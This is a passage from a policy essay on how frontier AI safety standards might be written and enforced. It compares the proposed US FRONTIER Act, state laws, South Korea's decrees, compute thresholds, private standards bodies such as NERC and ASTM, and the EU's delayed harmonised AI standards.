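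$20 million a year comes to $60 million over three years, less than a 160th of the FRONTIER Act's minimum AI spending for a "very large" developer over the same period. CAISI can judge a developer's security without matching its spending, but it needs to hire some of the people who could otherwise work for that developer.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services. The office can make regulations and must publish yearly reports, and large developers must register with it and pay towards its costs. The department's experience with bank cybersecurity is directly relevant to protecting model weights, but much less relevant to testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon. New York dropped its audit requirement, so the state will have no auditors to apply any standards the office writes. Illinois will have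 auditors, but nobody to write standards for them.

State emergency agencies are well placed to receive incident reports because they already operate around the clock and coordinate with the police and hospitals. They are much less suited to writing standards. Few of their staff are likely to know how to elicit a model's hidden abilities, so a legislature that gave them the job would have to fund a technical unit almost from scratch.

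Dividing the work would be better than choosing one of these bodies. CAISI could draft the technical requirements, and the Under Secretary could put them through rulemaking and enforce them. Both would be in the same department, so they would not need a new interagency agreement. The FRONTIER Act permits this arrangement, but a drafter who wanted to ensure it would require the Under Secretary to obtain and publish CAISI's advice.

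### South Korea's three levels of text

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, leaves the details to the executive. It requires companies whose AI systems exceed a certain amount of training computation to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life. They must also have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. A presidential decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the Minister of Science and ICT specifies in a public notice how companies must carry out these duties.

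This arrangement lets the government change each part at a different speed. Only the National Assembly can change the duty, but the cabinet can change the threshold by amending the decree, and the minister can revise the methods by issuing a new notice. The ministry also met its timetable. The Assembly passed the law in December 2024, the draft decree went out for 40 days of public comment in November 2025, and the decree was ready when the law took effect.

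South Korea's use of ministerial notices is fast, but it also lets a minister relax a testing method with less public argument than an American agency would face. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised at least a year's grace before imposing any fines. South Korea shows that a government can produce the detailed texts on time, but it is too early to know whether those texts change what a large developer does.

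### Should government have the last word?

The fullest case for keeping standard-setting in government is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal legislation from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). ARI accepts that developers have the deepest technical expertise and should contribute to the standards, but it doesn't think they should write them. It argues that if companies wrote the standards, or if the law adopted industry custom, the required level of safety would be whatever the companies already found convenient.

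Under ARI's plan, a regulator sets minimum standards for every developer's framework and revises them on a fixed cycle. It draws on companies' published commitments, CAISI's analysis, independent research and the findings of earlier examinations. Five subjects would be fixed in statute, so that no regulator could drop them:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- offensive cyber capability
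- automated AI research and development
- harmful manipulation
- autonomy, including loss of control

For each risk, a developer would have to explain its testing methods, why they are sufficient, what result would trigger a response, and when it would notify the government.

ARI separates the question of whether a company follows its framework from the question of whether the framework is good enough. The first is a technical matter that private verifiers could eventually help to assess. The second is a policy judgement that also shapes the next set of standards, so ARI would never delegate it. This distinction is sound, because a verifier who decides that a small chance of mass death is acceptable is making a choice for the public, rather than reporting a fact such as an unlocked server room. The FRONTIER Act would instead have its licensed IVOs judge whether frameworks are adequate.

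The blueprint also says that the standards must never fall below a level already set. ARI would let the regulator drop a technical measure that better science had made unnecessary, as long as the public's margin of safety did not shrink. That would prevent the regulator from weakening its standards the way companies can weaken their own frameworks. But it assumes that officials can compare safety margins before and after a change, which is hard to do when the tests are also changing. ARI also says that a developer which demonstrates a stronger measure can prompt the regulator to require it in the next cycle. A company with a cheap and effective safeguard might welcome this because its competitors would have to catch up, but a company might keep quiet about a safeguard that is expensive.

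The first objection to agency-written standards is that the government lacks expertise. ARI replies that Congress should provide dedicated funding and special hiring powers, such as those the national laboratories have, and argues that the government will eventually be short of examiners rather than competence. The recommendation is reasonable, but CAISI's budget suggests that Congress has not accepted it. Until it does, an agency will have to rely on the companies it regulates for most of its technical judgement, which blurs the difference between those companies contributing to a standard and writing it.

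A new administration can undo the work of even a well-funded agency. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued an export rule that covered the weights of some advanced models. By May, under a new president, it had announced that it would rescind the rule, before companies had to comply with most of it. A regulation that has been through public comment is harder to remove, because the agency normally has to propose the repeal, take comments and give reasons that a court will accept. Even then, an Under Secretary appointed by the Commerce Secretary could leave a strong rule in place and never investigate anyone.

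The FRONTIER Act offers some protection against that, because state attorneys general who opt in could also sue developers. But they could enforce only the federal requirements, and the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. If a future Under Secretary weakened the regulations, states could not compensate by adding their own. Under ARI's plan, complying with federal law would satisfy a state requirement only if the federal one covered the same conduct and was at least as protective, and states could set stricter requirements. Companies would lose some of the uniformity they want, but the public would not depend on one official's judgement.

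The objection about slow revision is the hardest to answer. ARI proposes quarterly reports on how far companies have automated their own research, so the regulator can see an acceleration coming. It also proposes an emergency power to halt dangerous activity, under which an order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. This power could contain an urgent danger while the standards were being revised, but officials would be tempted to use it instead of finishing them. According to ARI, the Trump administration already regularly prevents frontier model releases on unspecified criteria. With written standards, even slowly revised ones, companies would at least know in advance what they had to do.

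These objections are stronger against agency-written safety standards than against security standards. For security, officials can draw on established practice, and a rule that specifies the kind of attacker developers must defend against can remain useful as techniques change. Giving an agency both jobs is defensible, since someone accountable has to decide when a model is too dangerous to release, but Congress should expect the security rules to be better and to arrive sooner.

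### A threshold that can only rise

An agency can write excellent standards that apply to too few models. Section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary use regulation to raise, but not lower, the bill's thresholds for computation (10²⁶ operations), revenue and spending. Every two years the Under Secretary must consider whether an increase is warranted and publish the conclusion.

Allowing only increases in the threshold is sensible. As computing gets cheaper, more small companies and universities can afford a large training run, and a fixed threshold would gradually bring them under rules meant for a few very large companies. The restriction also leaves any decision to cover more companies with Congress.

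But developers are learning to do more with less computation. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations. The company had expected otherwise. Willison (2025) reported Anthropic's statement that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model, but that future models would be much bigger. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had warned that frontier AI laws relied too heavily on the assumption that progress comes from ever larger initial training runs.

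The bill counts both the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification by the developer. Counting reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and feedback, is sensible because it now accounts for much of what models can do. But *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic has clarified that its figure already includes this later training. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models would therefore still fall below the threshold under the bill's count.

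Suppose a company uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations for a model's original training and 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. The total is 8 × 10²⁵, so the bill does not treat the model as a frontier model. If the company later adds 3 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model is covered. Now suppose the company trains a separate model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, using answers written by a much larger model as training data. The new model could inherit many of the larger one's abilities, but the company could argue that the new model is exempt because the bill does not mention the computation used to produce the answers.

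The company's obligations depend on whether it has any model above the line. If it does, it is a frontier developer and, if it is big enough, must publish a framework and hire an auditor. But the FRONTIER Act only requires the framework to cover its frontier models. The company would not have to publish a transparency report before releasing a smaller model, and the theft of that model's weights would not count as a critical safety incident. If all its models are below the line, the bill does not cover the company, even if it has billions in revenue. Anthropic probably has at least one model above the line. A commenter replying to backslashN notes that Anthropic's statement about "most" models is consistent with its largest ones having used more.

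Section 3(f) also contradicts itself. It requires the Under Secretary to set the threshold at the level that best captures the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances are a reason to lower the threshold, but the Under Secretary could not set it at 10²⁵ even after concluding that this was the right level.

The gap could widen quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and less than 3 × 10²⁴ in two, when the first review of the threshold would be due. The estimate is an average and the pace may change, but a threshold that can only rise would be a safe choice only if the pace slowed dramatically.

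Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers since June, its co-founder Sam McCandlish says in 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He says that relying on 10²⁶ alone left an incident involving Hugging Face outside regulation. He also expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible than one that would mainly restrict other companies. At sixfold a year, though, a tenfold reduction makes up for only about 15 months of progress.

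Measuring capability directly would be better in principle. ARI starts from the same 10²⁶ figure, so its plan would initially miss many of the same models. But the plan would require the regulator to adjust the number and eventually adopt a workable definition based on capabilities. One candidate is pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before its later training. *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Kaplan's view that loss is a far better guide to capability than total training computation. But Kaplan also warns that a company can make its loss look worse without weakening the model, and that loss largely misses gains from reinforcement learning. A practical advantage of computation is that a company can estimate it before training begins and so know in advance that the law will apply.

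Congress could fix section 3(f) and keep computation as the first test. It could let the Under Secretary raise or lower the threshold, subject to a minimum set by Congress in the statute, and apply any reduction only to companies that already meet the revenue and spending tests, so that a lower threshold would not cover small developers. The Under Secretary would also need the power to designate a particular model below that minimum when CAISI's tests show that the model has dangerous capabilities.

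## Adopting standards written by private bodies

An agency that is short of staff can adopt a standard that a private body has already written. American governments do this for electrical wiring, medicines, toys and thousands of other products. The private body finds the engineers and organises the meetings, and the law adds a penalty for companies that don't follow the standard. But private bodies revise their standards, and some are too weak, so whoever drafts the law has to decide how much control the government will keep over the text.

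### Four ways to make a private standard count

Suppose that in 2027 a standards body publishes a standard for protecting model weights, and a legislature wants large developers to meet it. The table lists four ways to write that into law, starting with the one that leaves government the most control.

| Technique | What the law would say | Who decides whether a revision counts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed edition | developers shall comply with the 2027 edition | the legislature or agency, by amending its own text |
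| Approval | developers shall comply with the standards that the agency approves | the agency, which accepts each proposal or sends it back |
| Presumption | following the standard counts as reasonable care unless someone proves otherwise | the private body, though a regulator or court can still find that a developer fell short |
| Current edition | developers shall comply with the standard as revised from time to time | the private body alone |

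Citing a fixed edition is legally the safest technique. Federal agencies have to use it when they incorporate a standard into a regulation, because the Office of the Federal Register approves one edition at a time. But a fixed edition becomes outdated. The federal workplace rule on flammable liquids still rests largely on a fire-protection standard from 1969. A standard for protecting model weights could fail to cover an important method of attack after only a year or two.

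A presumption gives companies more freedom, because they can protect their weights in some other way as long as they can show that it works. The European Union's harmonised standards have this effect, and Colorado's 2024 AI Act used a similar idea. As originally passed, the Act gave a defence to a company that found and fixed a violation and otherwise followed NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or ISO/IEC 42001. If the standard is weak, this approach can protect careless companies from liability. Neither document sets a risk threshold, so following them is poor evidence that a frontier developer took reasonable care.

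A statute that adopts whichever edition of a private standard is current stays up to date with no effort from officials. Congress has done this for medicines since 1906. A drug sold under a name listed in the United States Pharmacopeia has to meet the strength and purity standards printed there, which a private nonprofit revises. The arrangement has lasted partly because chemists can settle most questions of purity by measurement. A private committee with the same power over frontier AI standards could drop a safeguard, which would reduce companies' legal duties without any official's approval. Some state constitutions may not allow a legislature to adopt future editions.

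### The federal preference for existing standards

In the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, Congress told federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards where they can. *OMB Circular A-119* (2016), the Office of Management and Budget's guidance on carrying out the Act, requires agencies to use these standards in their regulations and purchasing instead of writing their own, unless this would be "inconsistent with applicable law or otherwise impractical". An agency that writes its own standard must explain why in a report to the budget office, sent through NIST.

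The exception is wide because an agency can treat a standard as "impractical" if it is inadequate or doesn't serve the agency's regulatory needs. The preference would apply to the Under Secretary proposed in the FRONTIER Act, so a developer might argue that the office must use ISO/IEC 42001. The Under Secretary could answer that this standard covers only a company's management system, then write a stronger rule and file the report. If no suitable consensus standard exists, the Circular lets an agency use another private standard, write its own, or invite a standards body to develop one.

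The Circular also defines what makes a private body a consensus body. Anyone with an interest must be able to take part, and no single interest may dominate the decisions. The body must give participants notice of meetings, time to review drafts, and a fair way of resolving objections and appeals. Consensus means general agreement, so one company's refusal need not block a standard. A state legislature is not subject to the Circular, but it could copy these conditions into its own statute.

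Under one provision that is especially useful for frontier AI, agencies can ordinarily give less scrutiny to standards that are mainly empirical and cover terminology or measurement methods, but should more closely examine standards that involve less objective judgements. For example, an agency could adopt a private method for testing an encryption device after little scrutiny, but should look much harder at a private committee's view of how large a chance of a catastrophic cyberattack is acceptable.

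### Grid reliability: a private writer and a public approver

On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The electricity industry already had reliability standards, but utilities followed them voluntarily. Congress responded in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. Under that section, a single private organisation writes reliability standards and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) decides whether to make them mandatory. In July 2006 FERC chose the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to write the standards, according to FMLink's *FERC approves 83 NERC reliability standards* (2007).

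FERC ruled on the first 107 proposed standards in March 2007. The Federal Register (2007) lists its four options for each one: approve it, approve it and order changes, ask for more information, or send it back. FERC approved 83 and left 24 pending until it had more information. It also ordered NERC to make significant improvements to 56 of the 83, so two-thirds of the approved standards had serious known defects. Many of them did not yet address the recommendations of the official investigation into the blackout.

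FERC made the 83 standards mandatory anyway, and its rule took effect on 18 June 2007. It told NERC to concentrate on the most serious violations until the end of the year. This was a reasonable way to start, because utilities had to meet imperfect standards while NERC worked on better ones. An AI regulator could do the same with a security standard. The process took only about 22 months from the passage of the statute, but NERC started with standards that the industry had been writing for decades, and frontier AI has far less to build on.

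A private body's definitions can also narrow a law, as happened with the grid. Congress applied section 215 to the "Bulk-Power System". NERC's standards applied to the "bulk electric system", which regional organisations defined for themselves, generally as equipment operating at 100 kilovolts or more. FERC concluded that Congress's term covered more equipment, but it used NERC's definition at first so that companies would know what was covered. A new definition took effect only in July 2014. An AI committee could narrow a law on "model weights" in the same way, by writing a standard that covers only the finished model and not the copies a developer saves during training. A drafter can prevent this by defining the term in the statute and barring the standards body from using a narrower definition.

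FERC has also removed requirements. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (2013) retired 34 that did little for reliability or duplicated others. It withdrew 41 outstanding instructions to NERC, some because NERC had dealt with the problem in another way and some because they gave only general guidance. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Electric Reliability Organization Proposal to Retire Requirements in Reliability Standards* (2020) retired another 18 requirements and sent one proposed standard back to NERC, so FERC was still using its power to reject a standard 13 years after it approved the first ones.

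### Toy safety: revisions that take effect unless the agency objects

After a wave of recalls of toys with lead paint, Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, which made nearly all of an existing toy standard, ASTM F963, mandatory. ASTM International is a private standards body whose committees include manufacturers, testing laboratories and consumer groups. According to the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Safety Standard Mandating ASTM F963 for Toys* (2024), the standard became mandatory on 10 February 2009, and ASTM must tell the Commission whenever it revises the text. A revision becomes mandatory 180 days later unless the Commission decides within 90 days that it does not improve safety.

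Under this procedure, ASTM gave notice of a new edition on 23 October 2023. Among other changes, the edition made battery compartments harder for children to open. The Commission asked for public comments, received two, and found that the revisions either improved safety or did not affect it. The new edition became mandatory on 20 April 2024, about six months after the notice. An ordinary regulation of similar complexity would probably have taken years. Congress set up a similar procedure for some nursery products, and in March 2026 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) was using it to seek comments on a revised standard for toddler beds.

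The 2017 revision is a better test because the Commission objected to part of it. ASTM had exempted push and pull toys from an 85-decibel limit without holding a ballot. A decision was due by 30 November, and Commission staff recommended accepting everything except that exemption (Consumer Product Safety Commission, 2017). The Commission agreed, and the rest of the revision went ahead without delay.

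In 2023 ASTM set a new limit of 94 decibels for toys that a child pushes or pulls along. The old limit was lower, but it assumed that the toy was 25 centimetres from the child's ear. The noisy part of a push toy is usually near the floor, about 63.5 centimetres from a standing toddler's ear. The Commission's staff checked the calculation and accepted 92.3 decibels at the ear for an hour and a half of play. The test microphone is 50 centimetres from the toy, where the sound is louder by 20 × log₁₀(63.5/50), or about 2.1 decibels. That gives a limit of 94.4 decibels at the microphone, which the standard rounds to 94.

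The Commission could make both decisions because it employed people who understood the test. Suppose an AI standards body revised its testing standard to exempt models that a developer uses only internally. An agency with no model evaluators might not see within 90 days why that matters, and the exemption would then become law automatically. A frontier AI statute could reduce this risk by letting revisions that add protection take effect unless the agency objects, and requiring the agency's approval for any that remove or relax a requirement. The body would have to list every requirement it removed or relaxed, and the agency could cancel a revision if the list left one out.

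### Who could write frontier AI standards

Several existing bodies could take on part of the work, and the largest developers are planning a new one.

| Body | Who decides | Who pays | Main relevant publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC, through their joint AI committee | national standards bodies, one vote per country | member fees and sales of standards; employers cover most experts' time | ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems; guidance on risk management and impact assessment; rules for bodies that certify companies to 42001 |
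| IEEE, the engineers' association | ballot groups of engineers and organisations, with limits on any one interest's share | fees and sales; employers cover most participants' time | standards on ethical design, transparency and algorithmic bias |
| Frontier Model Forum | member companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | member companies | technical reports on capability testing, risk thresholds, safeguards and outside assessment |
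| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | not settled; Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are designing it | probably developers, if it follows its model | none yet |

ISO, IEC and IEEE have the procedures that federal agencies look for, but their AI standards mostly concern how an organisation manages AI or designs products. The Frontier Model Forum's reports would be more useful to a frontier AI auditor because people who test frontier models helped write them. But the Forum would fail the Circular's balance test because its members and funders are developers. Its reports would make good first drafts for a more balanced committee.

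The newest candidate is a standards body planned by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported OpenAI's confirmation of the project on 15 September 2026. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), the body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. Nobody has yet explained how it would enforce these standards.

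The companies modelled the plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Commission reviews FINRA's rules and can change them. A version without a government supervisor would lack the part that protects the public. The companies apparently understood this, since they first wanted federal oversight and dropped it only after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

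Private work done before any law passes can give later standard-setters a starting point. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes a voluntary agreement between the White House and leading developers as a path towards a standard for self-regulation. In December six companies also agreed on deadlines. Each is to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A committee could compare the six sets and start from the strongest. Similarly, the grid's voluntary standards gave FERC 107 texts to consider, though they had not prevented the blackout.

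A legislature should be careful about naming a new body in a statute before anyone knows how it will behave. In section 215, Congress set conditions for a standards body and left FERC to certify one that met them. An AI law could do the same and let the agency withdraw the certification. Both the planned authority and a competitor with fewer ties to developers could apply.

### Keeping developers from controlling the text

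Developers belong on these committees because they know which tests are practical. But a company also gains from a standard it already meets, especially if meeting it would be expensive for a smaller rival. Section 215 deals with this by requiring the standards body to be independent of the companies that own, operate and use the grid, while still giving them fair representation in choosing directors and keeping decision-making on its committees balanced. Independent trustees govern NERC, which gets most of its money from charges that electricity customers ultimately pay, under a budget that FERC approves. A utility that dislikes a standard therefore can't cut off that money by leaving.

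A frontier AI body needs similar protection, because three or four companies could otherwise supply most of its income. The statute could impose a compulsory levy on large developers, set by the agency. It could also forbid current employees of developers from holding a majority on the board or on any drafting committee. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and the industry. The same rules would suit people who write standards, since a committee member who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to accommodate it.

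The evidence for rules on committee membership is mixed. ASTM limits the share of votes that manufacturers can hold, but an exemption for noisy toys got into one of its standards without a vote, and an outside agency caught it on review. Brundage and colleagues want the government to give final approval to the standards of a proposed nonprofit that would oversee AI auditors, and the toy case supports that kind of check. A balanced committee will probably produce a better draft, but it should not have final approval.

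### Weak compromises and slow committees

A committee that needs broad agreement tends to settle on what most of its members already do. Legislation usually guards against this by letting the agency demand more. FERC can order NERC to improve a standard, as it did for 56 of the first 83. The toy law goes further by letting the Consumer Product Safety Commission add its own requirements.

The Commission has used that power for products that the toy standard covered poorly. Water beads swell when wet and can block a child's intestines. ASTM began covering such expanding materials in 2016 and widened its rules in 2023, but the Commission wanted stronger protection and told its staff to prepare a proposal. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (2025) issued its own requirements in December 2025. In the same month, the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Mandatory Toy Safety Standards* (2025)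 set performance requirements for neck floats, which hold a baby's head above water and posed fatal hazards that the toy standard did not specifically address. The power works, but the Commission took about two years to set its requirements for water beads. An AI agency would need the power to issue a temporary requirement while it prepared a permanent one.

Members of a standards body may also refuse to pass a standard that the regulator has ordered. In 2010 FERC found that industry voters could block changes it had required of NERC, and told NERC to change its rules. NERC's trustees can now step in when a vote fails. They first did so in August 2024, after voters had repeatedly rejected a standard on keeping solar, wind and battery plants connected during disturbances. A revised version passed that autumn, and FERC approved it in 2025. A frontier AI law should include a power to step in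 after failed votes from the start, because there are so few large developers that very few votes could stop a standard.

Committees are also slow. ASTM took six years to replace its 2017 toy standard with a new edition, and ISO allows up to three years to develop a standard. Section 215 lets FERC order NERC to write a standard on a particular subject, and the results depend heavily on the order. After gunmen damaged a California substation in 2013, FERC gave NERC 90 days to write a physical security standard. NERC delivered it in 78 days, and FERC approved it about six months later. The order was narrow. It asked for a standard requiring utilities to identify their most critical sites, assess the threats and plan how to protect them.

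A broader order took much longer. In July 2016 FERC told NERC to write a standard to guard against cyberattacks through suppliers' equipment and software. NERC submitted it in September 2017, FERC took another 13 months to approve it, and utilities did not have to comply until October 2020. Much of that delay came after NERC had finished its work. A legislature that wants standards quickly should set a deadline for the agency's review as well as for the draft, and encourage the agency to order one manageable piece at a time. For example, a standard for controlling who can copy model weights could be ready long before one that covers every route of theft.

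### Finding experts who don't work for developers

NERC has advantages that a frontier AI body would lack. Many utilities employ power engineers, universities train more, and an expert who upsets one company can find work at another. Frontier AI has few employers, and much of what their staff know about testing and securing models is confidential. An independent researcher may have the right skills but no access to the systems a standard would cover. NERC also spends more than $100 million a year, over ten times CAISI's budget.

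Money would help with part of this. The Circular warns that fees and other barriers can keep public interest groups and small companies out of standards work. A developer can easily afford to send three employees to meetings for two years, while a university laboratory can't spare one. A statute could use the levy to pay independent members and cover their travel. It could also give them secure access to relevant evidence, under the same confidentiality rules as auditors. Drafters have little direct evidence that these measures work in a field as concentrated as frontier AI, so they should require the body to publish who attended, who paid them and how they voted.

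Government experts can fill some of the remaining seats. The Circular encourages agency staff to take part in private standards bodies as equals, including by voting and helping to govern them. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examined nine US auditing regimes to see how involved government should be in auditing. Public bodies did more of the auditing where the possible harm to outsiders was serious, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive, and companies' claims were expensive to check. In aviation, public bodies helped to develop the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collected and judged the evidence, and government only checked the auditors.

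Frontier AI looks more like aviation in all four respects. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies participate directly in safety-critical model testing, and think that private firms under public oversight could handle most governance and security audits. They estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the United States might need hundreds of public employees for this. Their study describes how existing regimes divide the work but does not measure which ones succeed, so it is better evidence of what governments have found necessary than of what works best. The same division makes sense for writing standards. A private committee could draft most security standards and send them to the agency for approval. But government evaluators should help write the tests for dangerous capabilities from the first draft, because an agency that sees only the finished text will struggle to tell whether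 a test is too easy.

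## How the European Union's request for AI standards has gone

The European Union has run the largest test so far of leaving AI requirements to private standards bodies. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asked two of these bodies for standards more than a year before the AI Act became law in 2024. By late 2026 they had published one standard, and the EU had postponed the duties that the standards were supposed to explain. For general-purpose models, including the most capable ones, a group of independent experts instead wrote a code of practice in about nine months.

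### From a legal requirement to a technical standard

The AI Act classes software that ranks job applicants as high-risk because it can affect people's rights. The Act's essential requirements set out what a high-risk system must achieve, such as an appropriate level of accuracy and effective human oversight. They do not specify how often the software may wrongly reject a good candidate, or what the person overseeing it needs to see on the screen.

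Since 1985, EU legislation has stated the essential requirements and left the details to harmonised standards, which a recognised European standards body writes at the Commission's request. The three recognised bodies are CEN, CENELEC (electrical products) and ETSI (telecommunications). When a standard is finished, the Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

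A company that follows the standard then benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that its product meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The recruitment company could use another method, but would have to prove that the method was good enough. Companies that make some biometric systems can also assess their own products if they fully apply the harmonised standards. Otherwise, they must pay an outside assessor.

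### One standard in more than three years

The request went to CEN and CENELEC and covered ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Their Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) drafts the standards.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 |
| 22 May 2023 | the Commission requests the standards |
| 1 August 2024 | the AI Act enters into force |
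| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the first deadline |
| June 2025 | the Commission amends the request and extends the deadline to August |
| August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the second deadline |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures and aim for the end of 2026 |
| 27 July 2026 | a new law postpones the high-risk duties, six days before most of them were due to apply |
| October 2026 | CEN and CENELEC publish the first standard |

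The first standard, EN 18286, covers a company's quality management system, which is how it organises tasks such as design, testing and record-keeping. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN/CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its entry into force to 14 October. A published standard creates the presumption of conformity only if it is cited in the Official Journal. Officials review each standard before deciding whether to cite it, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The other standards were still in development in October, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its staff keep up to date.

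A management standard probably came first because standards bodies have written such standards for decades and can adapt the format to a new subject. They have much less experience specifying how accurate or robust an AI system must be, and a frontier safety standard would have to set requirements of that harder kind.

### Why the drafts were late

The Commission made its request while the AI Act was still a bill, so JTC 21 began work on requirements that could change. The final text appeared only nine months before the first deadline, and the amended request, which matched the Act as passed, arrived after that deadline.

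The committee also could not always rely on existing standards. CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* says that JTC 21 identifies and adopts suitable international standards. But the European Commission found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the AI Act's quality management requirement. In February 2026, it replied to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the standard and the Act had "foundational differences" over the concept of risk. ISO standards usually define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm.

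About a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, two months before they were due. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. Commission staff attend the committee's meetings only as observers and do not vote or draft, so they could point out weaknesses in the text but could not fix them.

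Their checklist requires a standard to be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests to be reproducible and objectively verifiable. These conditions are sensible for a text with legal effect, but they would be hard to meet when testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, because the result can depend on the tester's skill.

Some of the choices were political as well as technical. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho wrote in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a September 2025 letter opening an inquiry, that CEN and CENELEC had to make "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights. Engineers can measure how often recruitment software wrongly rejects women compared with men, but their training doesn't equip them to decide how large a difference the law should tolerate. A committee that works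 by consensus can take a long time to agree on that.

CEN and CENELEC (2025) responded to the missed deadlines with what they called exceptional measures. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a draft that passes its public enquiry to be published without the usual second vote. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. The warning deserves some weight because broad agreement is much of the reason for giving private standards legal effect. But the standards had already missed two deadlines under the ordinary procedure.

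In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) blames the Act, arguing that it overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that postponing the duties only bought time. If so, better management of the committee would not have been enough. The Commission's review points to a more ordinary explanation for at least part of the delay. Overlaps between standards and confusion about their scope are to be expected when a single committee drafts on ten connected subjects at once.

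### Who sits on the committee

Outsiders cannot easily find out whose interests JTC 21's members represent. The committee's internal platform shows which national standards body appointed each expert, but not the expert's employer. The code of conduct forbids participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes.

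Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 55 percent of the 143 members it looked at represented companies or consultancies, 16 percent came from academia and 9 percent represented civil society, according to the article *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. The Commission instead cites a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. A questionnaire can miss people who don't reply, and an independent expert may also be a consultant with corporate clients. Outsiders can't tell which count is more accurate because there is no public list of affiliations.

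Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman about the secrecy and the balance of interests. It wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that such a rule would exclude the companies that build AI systems and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. This is a good reason to allow members with conflicts of interest, but a much weaker reason not to make them disclose those conflicts.

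The inquiry closed on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that Anjinho found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and suggested ways to do so.

The EU already funds some groups to make standards work more balanced. Each year it gives an average of €1.37 million to a consumer group, €833,000 to an environmental group and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation for work on standards of all kinds. A small-business organisation, which receives €1.65 million, leads the working group responsible for the quality management standard, the only one finished so far. The consumer group has experts in every working group, while the environmental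 group mostly monitors the work. Grants can evidently help such groups take part and sometimes lead, but the Commission's own evaluation found that the groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

### The Digital Omnibus postpones the duties

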